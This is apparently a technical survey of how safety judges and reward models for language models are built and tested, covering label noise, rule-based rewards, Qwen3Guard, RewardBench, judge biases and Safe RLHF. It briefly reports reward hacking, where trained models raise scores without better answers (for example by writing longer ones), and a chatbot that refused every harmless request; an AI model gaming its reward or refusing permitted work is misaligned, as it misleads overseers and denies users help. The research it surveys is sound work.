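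Even a very good reward model would show a resistance of roughly 26% if Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with each other about as often as the BeaverTails rankers did. Suppose three-quarters of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. Two annotators picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time, which is about the rate for BeaverTails' helpfulness rankings. A perfect reward model that always chose A would still contradict a quarter of the individual labels. The GPT-4 Turbo marks fit this explanation, since they showed no preference on 73% of pairs, although two yes-or-no marks can't distinguish many answers that differ in quality. Revel and colleagues say that the cause could be noisy human comparisons or a reward model too weak to tell the answers apart, and their experiment doesn't show which.

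### Removing doubtful items or flipping them

If a label looks wrong, a developer can delete the item or reverse the label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on the Helpful and Harmless data, PKU-SafeRLHF, and two general datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned version, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. They scored the results with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

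The most consistent method had six reward models vote and treated a comparison as doubtful when more than half of them contradicted it. These are the average scores after each treatment (higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable):

| Dataset | No cleaning | Doubtful items removed | Doubtful labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
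| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing comparisons worked best on all four, and flipping them did worse than no cleaning on three. The causes Yeh and colleagues found explain why. Flipping corrects a mislabelled comparison, but if both answers are harmful, it only teaches the model to prefer the other harmful answer.

On the Helpful and Harmless data, however, flipping labels beat removing items, 6.84 to 6.28, when the rule required all six models to contradict the label. This would make sense if clear mistakes are more common where the models are unanimous. Removing items can also do harm. Even under the unanimous rule, it cut the score on PKU-SafeRLHF to 3.27, about half the score from the uncleaned data.

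It is unclear whether the benchmark found errors or disagreement because, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, no verified set of correct labels exists for comparison. When they read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 items, many had a bad prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Using one reward model to grade the work of six others was also somewhat circular. However, GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 test prompts per dataset also favored removing flagged items over flipping their labels on all four datasets under the majority rule.

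All this evidence is about comparisons, and it only partly applies to acceptability labels. Two bad answers cause no difficulty for acceptability labels, but removing doubtful labels has a different drawback. Doubtful labels tend to be on borderline answers, and a judge that never trains on such answers will be least reliable where the standard is hardest to apply. Deleting them from a reference set would also make the judge look better than it is, as probably happened in the BlenderBot tests. It seems better to spend human time on them. Yeh and colleagues similarly suggest having annotators recheck a label when every reward model contradicts it, and assigning extra annotators where the models are split.

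### Where the answers come from

Even when the labels are accurate, the answers may be the wrong ones to collect. Every unacceptable answer in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B in 2023, is about 60 words long, and replies to the first question in a conversation. Over half of the labels in both releases are "unsafe".

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In the test of four models on 140 prompts, Ji and colleagues found that the judgments of people, GPT-4 and their trained judge differed more on the answers of the two Alpaca models than on those of two better-behaved models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 81.68% figure comes from annotators reading Alpaca's answers, and it might be higher or lower for another model's.

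PKU-SafeRLHF, the group's 2024 dataset, changed the method more than the models. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues generated one answer at default settings and ten at a higher temperature, then removed garbled answers and kept good ones that differed from each other. This reduced garbled and unclear text by 32% compared with BeaverTails. They say that sharing the labelling with an AI system made the labels more consistent, though a consistent bias in that system would have the same effect. The answers again came from three small Llama-based models, which the researchers sensibly chose over larger models and finished chatbots so that other academics could repeat the training on a single machine with eight processors. As a result, when Yeh and Li used the dataset as a test bed in 2025, they were working with the mistakes of small, lightly trained models.

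Current models probably fail in other ways. A long, fluent answer can be fine for nine paragraphs and unacceptable in the tenth, but a judge trained on 60-word answers has few such examples in its training data. BeaverTails has no examples of mistakes that build up over a long conversation, because the team kept only first questions.

Even if a newer model's mistakes looked the same, a larger share of the judge's flags would be wrong if those mistakes were rarer. The judge trained on PKU-SafeRLHF caught 94% of unsafe pairs in its test and wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. If a newer model gave unacceptable answers 1% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would catch 94 of the 100 bad answers in a sample of 10,000, but it would also flag about 757 good ones. Only 11% of its flags would be correct.

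A developer can test how well old labels work for a new model by having people label some of the new model's answers under the same standard. But at a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about ten unacceptable ones, so the annotators would have to search for failures, much as the red-teamers did.

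## Building a judge from the labels and testing it

A developer can fine-tune a judge on many labelled answers, adjusting its parameters until its verdicts match the labels. Alternatively, the developer can write instructions for a general-purpose model and use a small reference set to find where the instructions fail. Developers can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a judge to follow whatever policy it receives at run time.

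A fine-tuned judge can be small and cheap to run, but if the standard changes, the developer may have to relabel the data and retrain the judge. With an instructed judge, the developer can edit the instructions instead, but the judge has to be a capable model, and the developer has to pay to run it on every answer.

### Rule-based rewards: 518 labelled answers

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* how OpenAI built an instructed judge. In one experiment, some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm had preferred answers with a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such mistakes often means collecting new data, so the researchers wanted a reward they could edit.

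The standard sorts requests into categories within four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and assigns each category one of three kinds of response. A request for help with a crime should get a short refusal. A user in distress should get a sympathetic reply that still declines to describe methods of self-harm. Everything else should get a proper answer, including borderline requests such as classifying or summarising harmful text.

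The researchers observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they grade an answer against a long policy. So they broke the standard into 21 *propositions*, statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content". The judge, which they call a grader, reads the prompt, the answer and the instructions for one proposition, and outputs "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" is used as the score for that proposition. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the request. For example, a statement of inability to help is required when the user wants help with a burglary, but is a fault when the user has lost the key to a shed.

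The researchers used the human labels to build a reference set of 518 answers: 268 to requests that deserve a proper answer, 132 to requests that call for a short refusal and 118 to requests that call for a sympathetic refusal. A model wrote conversations varied enough to cover the propositions, and the researchers marked each proposition true or false by hand. They then ran the grader on the set, read its mistakes, rewrote its instructions and repeated the process.

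How well this works depends heavily on the size of the grader:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on "threatening language" | Accuracy on "inability to comply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 97.7% | 29.1% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

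The largest model was comparable in size to GPT-4. The smallest did worse than chance, and the results on individual propositions suggest why. Few of the answers contain threats, so a grader will be right about nearly all of them if it always says "no" and wrong about nearly all of them if it always says "yes". The two smallest graders seem to have mostly repeated one answer in this way. Their averages therefore depend partly on which answer they repeated, and the small grader's 97.6% on threats doesn't show that it could recognise one. The largest grader was weakest, at 82.9%, on whether an answer is complete and accurate, which is the proposition that takes the most knowledge to check.

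The 93.6% may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy. Mu and colleagues list a split of the reference set into 351 answers for training and 167 for testing, but the margins of error on the accuracies are about what a sample of all 518 would give. If the test did use all 518, it included the 351 answers that had already guided the rewriting of the instructions.

### From propositions to a reward

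The policy model needs one number per answer, so the researchers added the propositions to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. Most features are the probabilities of single propositions. Five more are the probabilities that the answer belongs to broad classes such as "ideal" or "disallowed", which the researchers get by multiplying the relevant proposition probabilities and rescaling the products. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of response the request calls for.

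To find the weights, the researchers needed answers in a known order of quality, and they had a model write them. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, it might write a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (a lecture, say, or a change of subject) and one answer with disallowed content. The order follows from the standard, so nobody has to rank anything. For every pair, fitting tries to shrink

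$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a proper refusal 1 point and an answer with disallowed content 3 points. With all weights at zero, the loss is 3. If the weight on "contains disallowed content" is −4, and the grader assigns a 95% probability that the second answer contains it and 0% that the refusal does, the totals become −0.8 for the second answer and 1 for the refusal. The refusal now leads by more than 1 point, so the loss is zero and this pair no longer changes the weights.

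With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Before training, a developer can check on held-out pairs how often a flawed answer outscores the ideal one. For requests that deserve a proper answer, this happened in 32.7% of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest.

The rules go directly into the reward. The alternative is to have people apply the rules to thousands of answers and train a reward model on the results. Mu and colleagues did this for their human-feedback baseline, and their first attempt produced a chatbot that refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the human data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up 1% of its comparisons. The researchers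 fixed the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50 and retrained the baseline.

### What the score of 97.1 measures

The final comparison involved three chatbots. One had trained only on helpfulness data. The second had also trained on human safety ratings, from annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months and scored four answers per prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based rewards. These are the results when people judged the answers:

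| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues call the combined score F1. It is the harmonic mean of the safety and usefulness of the finished chatbot's answers, so it can't be compared with a classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall.

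The rule-based chatbot outscored the one with human ratings entirely because it refused fewer harmless requests, and it was slightly less safe. The score also ranks the chatbot without any safety data above the one with human ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about using the score alone. On 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, only 69.3% of answers from the chatbot without safety data were free of disallowed content, against 96.0% with rule-based rewards and 99.8% with human ratings. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably choose the human ratings.

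The human evaluation covered only 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a short refusal. The evaluators were members of the research team, although they didn't know which chatbot had written which answer. An automated evaluation on over 1,300 other prompts gave a smaller gap, 94.4 against 91.1, but it used the same propositions as the training, which could have favoured the rule-based chatbot. The researchers also trained a version on human ratings of only 518 answers, and it did somewhat worse than either full version on both safety and refusals. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this comparison is rough.

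People still had to write the standard and the propositions, label the 518 answers, tune the instructions and evaluate the result. The helpfulness score also depends on a much larger set of human comparisons, which the rules don't replace. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply where quality doesn't break down into statements that a model can check, as when judging essays.

### Qwen3Guard: labels by vote

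The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a family of judges from the Chinese company Alibaba, on over 1.19 million examples. The judges have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. About 59% of the training examples are responses and the rest are prompts. People labelled a small part of the examples.

Models wrote many of the prompts, starting from a few seeds for each category of harm. Some prompts come in pairs with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a cake" and a request to make something dangerous, so that the judge can't learn to flag the words "how to make". Finished chatbots rarely write unsafe answers, so the team got those from base models, which have had no safety training. The team also collected the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which BeaverTails and the other early sets don't contain.

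Several of the company's general-purpose models then labelled the data by following written instructions. The team combined the models' votes into final labels, using a small set of manually labelled examples as the reference. The resulting safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set.

That is good, but a set this large could still contain many errors. If half the examples were unsafe and precision and recall were both 90%, a tenth of the labels, or about 119,000, would be wrong. As with human annotators, voting can't correct mistakes that the voters share, and all the named voters are Qwen models, so they probably share some.

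The team then used more models to clean the labels. It split the data in half, trained a strict judge and a lenient one on each half, and had them label the other half. It made the judges strict or lenient by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples, but the report is inconsistent about which mix had which effect. When the two judges disagreed about an example, the team labelled it "controversial", a third class between safe and unsafe. The team then did another round of relabelling across halves, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Developers who use the finished judge can count the controversial class as either safe or unsafe.

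The human work was writing the policy, labelling the reference and validation sets, spot-checking translations and labelling one new test set by hand. So Qwen3Guard's large dataset also depended on a small reference set. OpenAI used its small set to correct the judge's instructions directly, while Qwen3Guard used its set to guide the models that labelled the training data. Any misreading of the standard in Qwen3Guard's small set could therefore spread to much of the 1.19 million examples.

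### Held-out labels, pairs and best-of-N

The usual first test of a judge is to compute its precision, recall and F1 on labelled answers held back from training. These answers normally come from the same models and annotators as the training answers, so the scores show how the judge will do under the same conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges under changed conditions and found that their performance depends on which model wrote the answers and the kind of harm involved.

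Reward models have no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so developers test them by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which the judge scores the better answer higher. Until 2024, developers mostly measured this on data held out from training, where annotators disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60–70%. To get past that limit, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It consists of 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of which is better for a checkable reason. In the code section, for example, one program works and the other has a bug. Guessing would score 50%, and the best open model in the first results scored 89.0% overall and 92.2% on safety.

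The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them the better answer is a refusal, and in 250 it is a helpful reply to a harmless question that contains an alarming word. A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%, well above guessing, without reading the question. A mediocre judge that makes mistakes on both kinds of pair could get the same score, so a developer has to look at the two kinds separately.

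In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the judge picks one. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a test based on this, in which a judge passes an item only if it scores the best answer above all the others. GPT-4o's harmlessness score fell from 81.4% on the pairwise version to 68.2% on this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 76.4% to 51.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 66.1% to 29.9%.

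Much of that fall is expected, because the judge has to get several comparisons right at once. If a judge gets 81.4% of comparisons right and its mistakes are independent, it will pick the best answer over two rivals 66% of the time. GPT-4o did about that well, and the other two judges did worse than the same calculation predicts (58% and 44%), although some lists may have had more than two rivals. The labels in this benchmark came from GPT-4 Turbo, and human annotators agreed with them on 78% of the harmlessness pairs in a sample. A score of 81% is therefore hard to interpret, especially when the top scorer comes from the same company as the labeller.

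*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also moved to longer lists of answers. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. The best model averaged 84.1%, and its weakest result was 66.3%, on following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. One section uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether a judge gives the good answers similar scores, all higher than those of the wrong answers.

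Safety was among the easier sections, and the best judges scored near 97%. Each safety item has one answer that declines and three that comply, and only one answer can be right, so the section as described doesn't seem to penalise a judge that favours refusals too much. All these benchmarks compare answers with one another, so a developer still needs acceptability labels to check where a judge separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

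### Tests in other languages

Most of the tests described so far are wholly or mainly in English. The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and tested it on English, Chinese and multilingual benchmarks. Labelled safety data is scarce outside a few languages, so the team used a model to translate its examples into 15 more languages. It checked the translations for mixed languages, had a model review them, and had people read a random sample.

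These checks can find bad translations, but a good translation may still need a different label. For example, an answer that gives a US hotline number may help someone in Ohio, but an accurate Korean translation of it is little use to someone in Seoul. If the test set also consists of translated examples with their original labels, the judge will score well on such cases by repeating the mistake. A better test would have native speakers label answers that a model wrote in their language. It would also report results for each language separately, because a judge that is excellent in English and poor in Thai can have a respectable average.

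### When the test is also training data

A score on a public benchmark means less if the judge, or the model it was built from, has trained on the benchmark's items. This *contamination* is hard to rule out because researchers keep reusing a small number of datasets. XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, appears in RewardBench, in OpenAI's evaluation of rule-based rewards and in the tests of Qwen3Guard. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF were released as training data, but the Qwen Team uses both as tests.

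Separating a dataset's training and test portions keeps a judge from memorising the test answers, but the judge still learns the habits of the annotators and of the models that wrote the answers. This gives it an advantage on the test portion that it won't have on a new chatbot's answers. A search for identical text also misses translated or reworded copies, and judges now train on a lot of both.

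About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Without such a check, a benchmark might appear to predict a model's later test results only because it shares prompts with those tests. The researchers also compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their scores on the first version. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the researchers had trained themselves, which they take as a hint that developers had been tuning their models to the first version.

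The safety section has weaker protection than the rest because its prompts come from CoCoNot, which was already public. RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025, so any judge built after that may have seen its prompts. Developers who want a clean test need to keep some labelled answers private and replace them from time to time.

### Judges that respond to the wrong features

A judge can agree with people on a test set for bad reasons. If most of the safe answers in the set begin with an apology, a judge that looks for apologies will do well. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models for this, using 2,303 pairs of answers that three people each had compared for safety. They took an answer, made a copy with an apology in front and the rest unchanged, and asked each judge which was safer. The right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the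 copy with the apology almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points out of 100. GPT-4o's was 83. Command R leaned the other way by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the two Command models.)

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two chatbots and all of one chatbot's answers included the apology. The apology changed that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 points, while swapping the order in which the judge read the answers changed it by up to 29. Larger models weren't reliably steadier than small ones, and the judges that agreed best with people weren't always the hardest to mislead. Combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

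These models dated from 2024 or earlier and were comparing answers. Judges that label one answer at a time have a related weakness. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could increase the share of harmful answers missed by a safety judge by as much as 24 percentage points.

Some results with newer models are better. In *EviSafe* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, a GPT-5.4 judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 200 records, with a kappa of 0.89. Its task was easier than most judges' because it compared each output with a short human-checked description of the right answer under a fixed set of rules. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had three judges assess the same versions of various models. The judges ranked the versions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations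 of 0.95 to 0.98, but differed more on the percentage of unsafe answers. A judge whose percentages are wrong may therefore still identify the safer of two versions correctly, but the disagreement over percentages matters a good deal when judges label single answers.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

Developers test a judge to learn what kind of model it will produce. Benchmark scores predict a judge's performance in best-of-N selection fairly well. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its test picked better answers to programming and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models on lists of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked.

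Training is a harder case than best-of-N, where the judge chooses among ordinary answers from a model that stays the same. In training, the policy model changes to get higher scores, so it will drift towards any kind of answer that the judge overrates, including kinds that no benchmark covers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, a higher RewardBench score was correlated with worse results after training.

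When Malik and colleagues trained a policy model against 17 reward models, low benchmark scores partly predicted poor results, but above about 50%, higher scores brought little gain. Some of the highest scorers did badly because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy model's. The researchers conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing reward models of several sizes. Policy models trained against a small one raised their scores largely by writing longer answers, and the report concludes that this kind of weakness in a reward model matters more than its RewardBench score.

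In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They trained the same policy model separately with two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy model kept improving on other tests only when trained with Qwen3-14B, and it collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

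The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge rightly prefers the comforting answer but gives that answer's bulleted list as the reason. A policy model trained on that judge would learn to write lists. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

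Across the judges that Lai and colleagues trained with, a judge's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the quality of the resulting policy model. The correlation rose above 0.9 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also right. The effect is probably real, but these correlations are not very reliable. There were only a handful of judges, and on one benchmark their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, so a weak correlation there is unsurprising. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, so a "right" reason is roughly one that Gemini 3 Pro would give.

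*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports weak correlations between benchmark rankings and later results, for reward models that try to match individual users. Its own rankings correlated at 0.26 with results from best-of-N selection and 0.37 with results from training, and two older benchmarks had lower correlations. All of these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked, so they are weak evidence.

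Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward models that compare answers for general quality. These studies don't directly test whether a judge's F1 on acceptability labels predicts how safe the trained model will be. For now, the only dependable check is to do a short training run and have people review the model's answers.

### When unacceptable answers are rare

Many tests of judges use about as many unacceptable answers as acceptable ones. On a balanced sample of 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the humans agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.74 on whether a final response was unsafe. A working chatbot produces a much smaller share of unacceptable answers, so a judge that does well on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the answers it flags in use, as the figures for the PKU-SafeRLHF judge suggested.

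Suppose 200 out of 10,000 answers are unacceptable. A judge has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged answers, or 27%, are unacceptable, and the judge's F1 is 0.41. Acceptable answers outnumber unacceptable ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the acceptable answers produces more wrong flags than correct ones. On a test set with 5,000 answers of each kind, the same judge would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92.

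Whether 27% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If people read all 670 flagged answers, they find 90% of the bad answers in the full set by reading a fifteenth of it. If the flags are used directly as penalties in training, nearly three in four will penalize an acceptable answer, and many of those will probably be the careful, borderline answers that a developer most wants to keep.

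The false-alarm rate matters most here, and small balanced tests measure it imprecisely. If a judge wrongly flags two of the 40 acceptable answers in a set of 80, its measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. On 10,000 answers, 200 of them unacceptable, a judge with 90% recall would then have a precision between 65% and 10%. A developer choosing what to label should therefore include many more acceptable answers than a balanced set has, particularly ones that resemble violations.

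Once the judge is running, people can measure its precision by labelling a few hundred of the answers it flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because the unacceptable answers it missed are among those it passed. In the example, it missed 20 of the 9,330 answers it passed, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one.

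## Turning verdicts into a training signal

Even with an accurate judge, the developer has to decide how its verdicts change the policy model. The judge's score can serve as a reward or set a limit on harm during training. Without a reward, the developer can train directly on good and bad answers or use the judge to discard the bad ones. A judge's mistakes do more damage under some of these methods than others.

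### A reward for each answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a safety judge's scores as a reward when it trained R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), much of the reinforcement learning used mathematics, programming and logic problems, whose results a program can check. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness.

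The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with model-written answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It is *pointwise*, meaning that it scores one answer at a time:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = RM_{\text{safety}}(y)$$

The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point, and made sure the preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. The safety model was trained on answers labeled individually, so these steps weren't needed. It scores the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scores only the final summary.

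Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its answers received only that set's reward. Answers to safety prompts therefore received no reward for being useful. The rule-based rewards that OpenAI tested avoid this by adding safety features to a helpfulness score for the same answer.

Training doesn't use the scores directly. For each prompt the policy model writes a group of answers (16 in R1's case), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

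$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group has four unacceptable answers, which the safety model scores −1, −1, −3 and −3. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two answers get an $A_i$ of +1 and become more likely. Four acceptable answers with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 would get the same values of $A_i$. Scoring answers relative to their group therefore discards the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable, which was the reason for collecting labels instead of comparisons.

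This does little harm in a group with both acceptable and unacceptable answers, where the acceptable ones score higher if the judge is right. It matters more when the policy model rarely writes an acceptable answer. It could also matter when all the answers are fine, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small score differences that may be only noise from the judge.

DeepSeek limited how long it trained on learned rewards. The second stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general prompts and preference-based rewards. DeepSeek found that more steps with preference-based rewards could lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy model gets high scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for problems with checkable results.

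### A cost model and a limit

A developer who adds a safety score to a helpfulness score has to choose how much weight each gets. Too little weight on safety lets a harmful answer score well if it is helpful enough, and too much teaches the policy model to refuse. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, adjusted the weight automatically during training. They collected labels in the same two stages as BeaverTails.

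Their method needs an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model*, which scores how harmful an answer is. A cost above zero means unacceptable and a cost below zero means acceptable. For a pair of answers to prompt $x$, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first part is the *ranking term*. It looks like the usual loss for comparisons, but the "winner" $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer. Of the two answers about cooked rice, "about two months" is the winner here, although it would lose an ordinary comparison. A cost model trained with this formula on ordinary preference data would give higher harm scores to less harmful answers.

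The other two parts make up the *sign term*, which uses the acceptability labels. Here $s$ is −1 for a safe answer and +1 for an unsafe one. Suppose the cost model gives an answer a cost of −2. If the label is safe, $s\,C = 2$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13. If the label is unsafe, $s\,C = -2$ and the loss is 2.13. Unlike the ranking term, the sign term pushes the costs of both rice answers above zero. Dai and colleagues describe the sign term as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the line, with a cost of 0.

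Ideally, training would maximise helpfulness while keeping every answer's cost at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a constant that tightens the limit. To solve the problem, they gave the cost a penalty weight $\lambda$ and trained the policy model to maximise $R - \lambda C$. The weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

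Suppose the policy model can give two answers to a prompt. Answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Their totals are

$$A:\; 3 - 1.5\lambda \qquad\qquad B:\; 2 + \lambda$$

With no penalty, A wins 3 to 2. The totals are equal when $1 = 2.5\lambda$, so B wins once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 1, B wins 3 to 1.5.

The same example shows a weakness of limiting the average cost. If the policy model gives answer A with probability $p$, its average cost is $1.5p - (1-p)$, which is at most zero when $p$ is at most 0.4. With $d = 0$, the best policy under this constraint therefore gives the unacceptable answer 40% of the time, because B's negative cost offsets A's positive cost. Setting $d$ to 0.5 cuts A's share to 20%, and setting it to 1 removes A. A real cost model scores many different answers, so the right value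 of $d$ isn't obvious in advance.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of labelling and training. In each round they collected labels on the latest model's answers, and from the second round they added prompts that had led it to give bad answers. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The researchers compared the self-adjusting weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the self-adjusting weight when GPT-4 judged the answers.

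### The BeaverTails experiments

In 2023, Ji and colleagues trained a model with an early version of this method and tested which parts of the method mattered. They used the smaller BeaverTails release, in which a single annotator labelled each pair. The resulting cost model gave the right sign to 95.62% of held-out answers, but ranked the more harmful of two answers first only 74.37% of the time.

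The sign accuracy is suspiciously high. The agreement rate in the larger release implied that about one in ten labels from a single annotator was wrong, so even a perfect judge should match only about 90% of such labels. The annotators of the smaller release may have been more consistent. Many of the test answers may also have been in the training set, because each answer appears in two comparisons on average and the researchers may have divided the data by comparison. The first-round cost model of Dai and colleagues has the same sign accuracy to two decimal places and is presumably the same model. In their next two rounds, with answers from newer policy models, sign accuracy was 84.54% and 85.88%.

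Ji and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. These are the shares of comparisons that each trained model won:

| Training signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with ranking and sign terms | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| 14 classifiers, highest probability as cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| 14 classifiers, average probability as cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
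| One ranking that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Each of the 14 classifiers detected one harm category. Averaging their outputs measures harm poorly, because an answer that certainly falls in only one category gets a cost of just 1/14, or about 0.07. Taking the highest probability fixes that, but the model trained this way still did much worse than the one trained with the full cost model.

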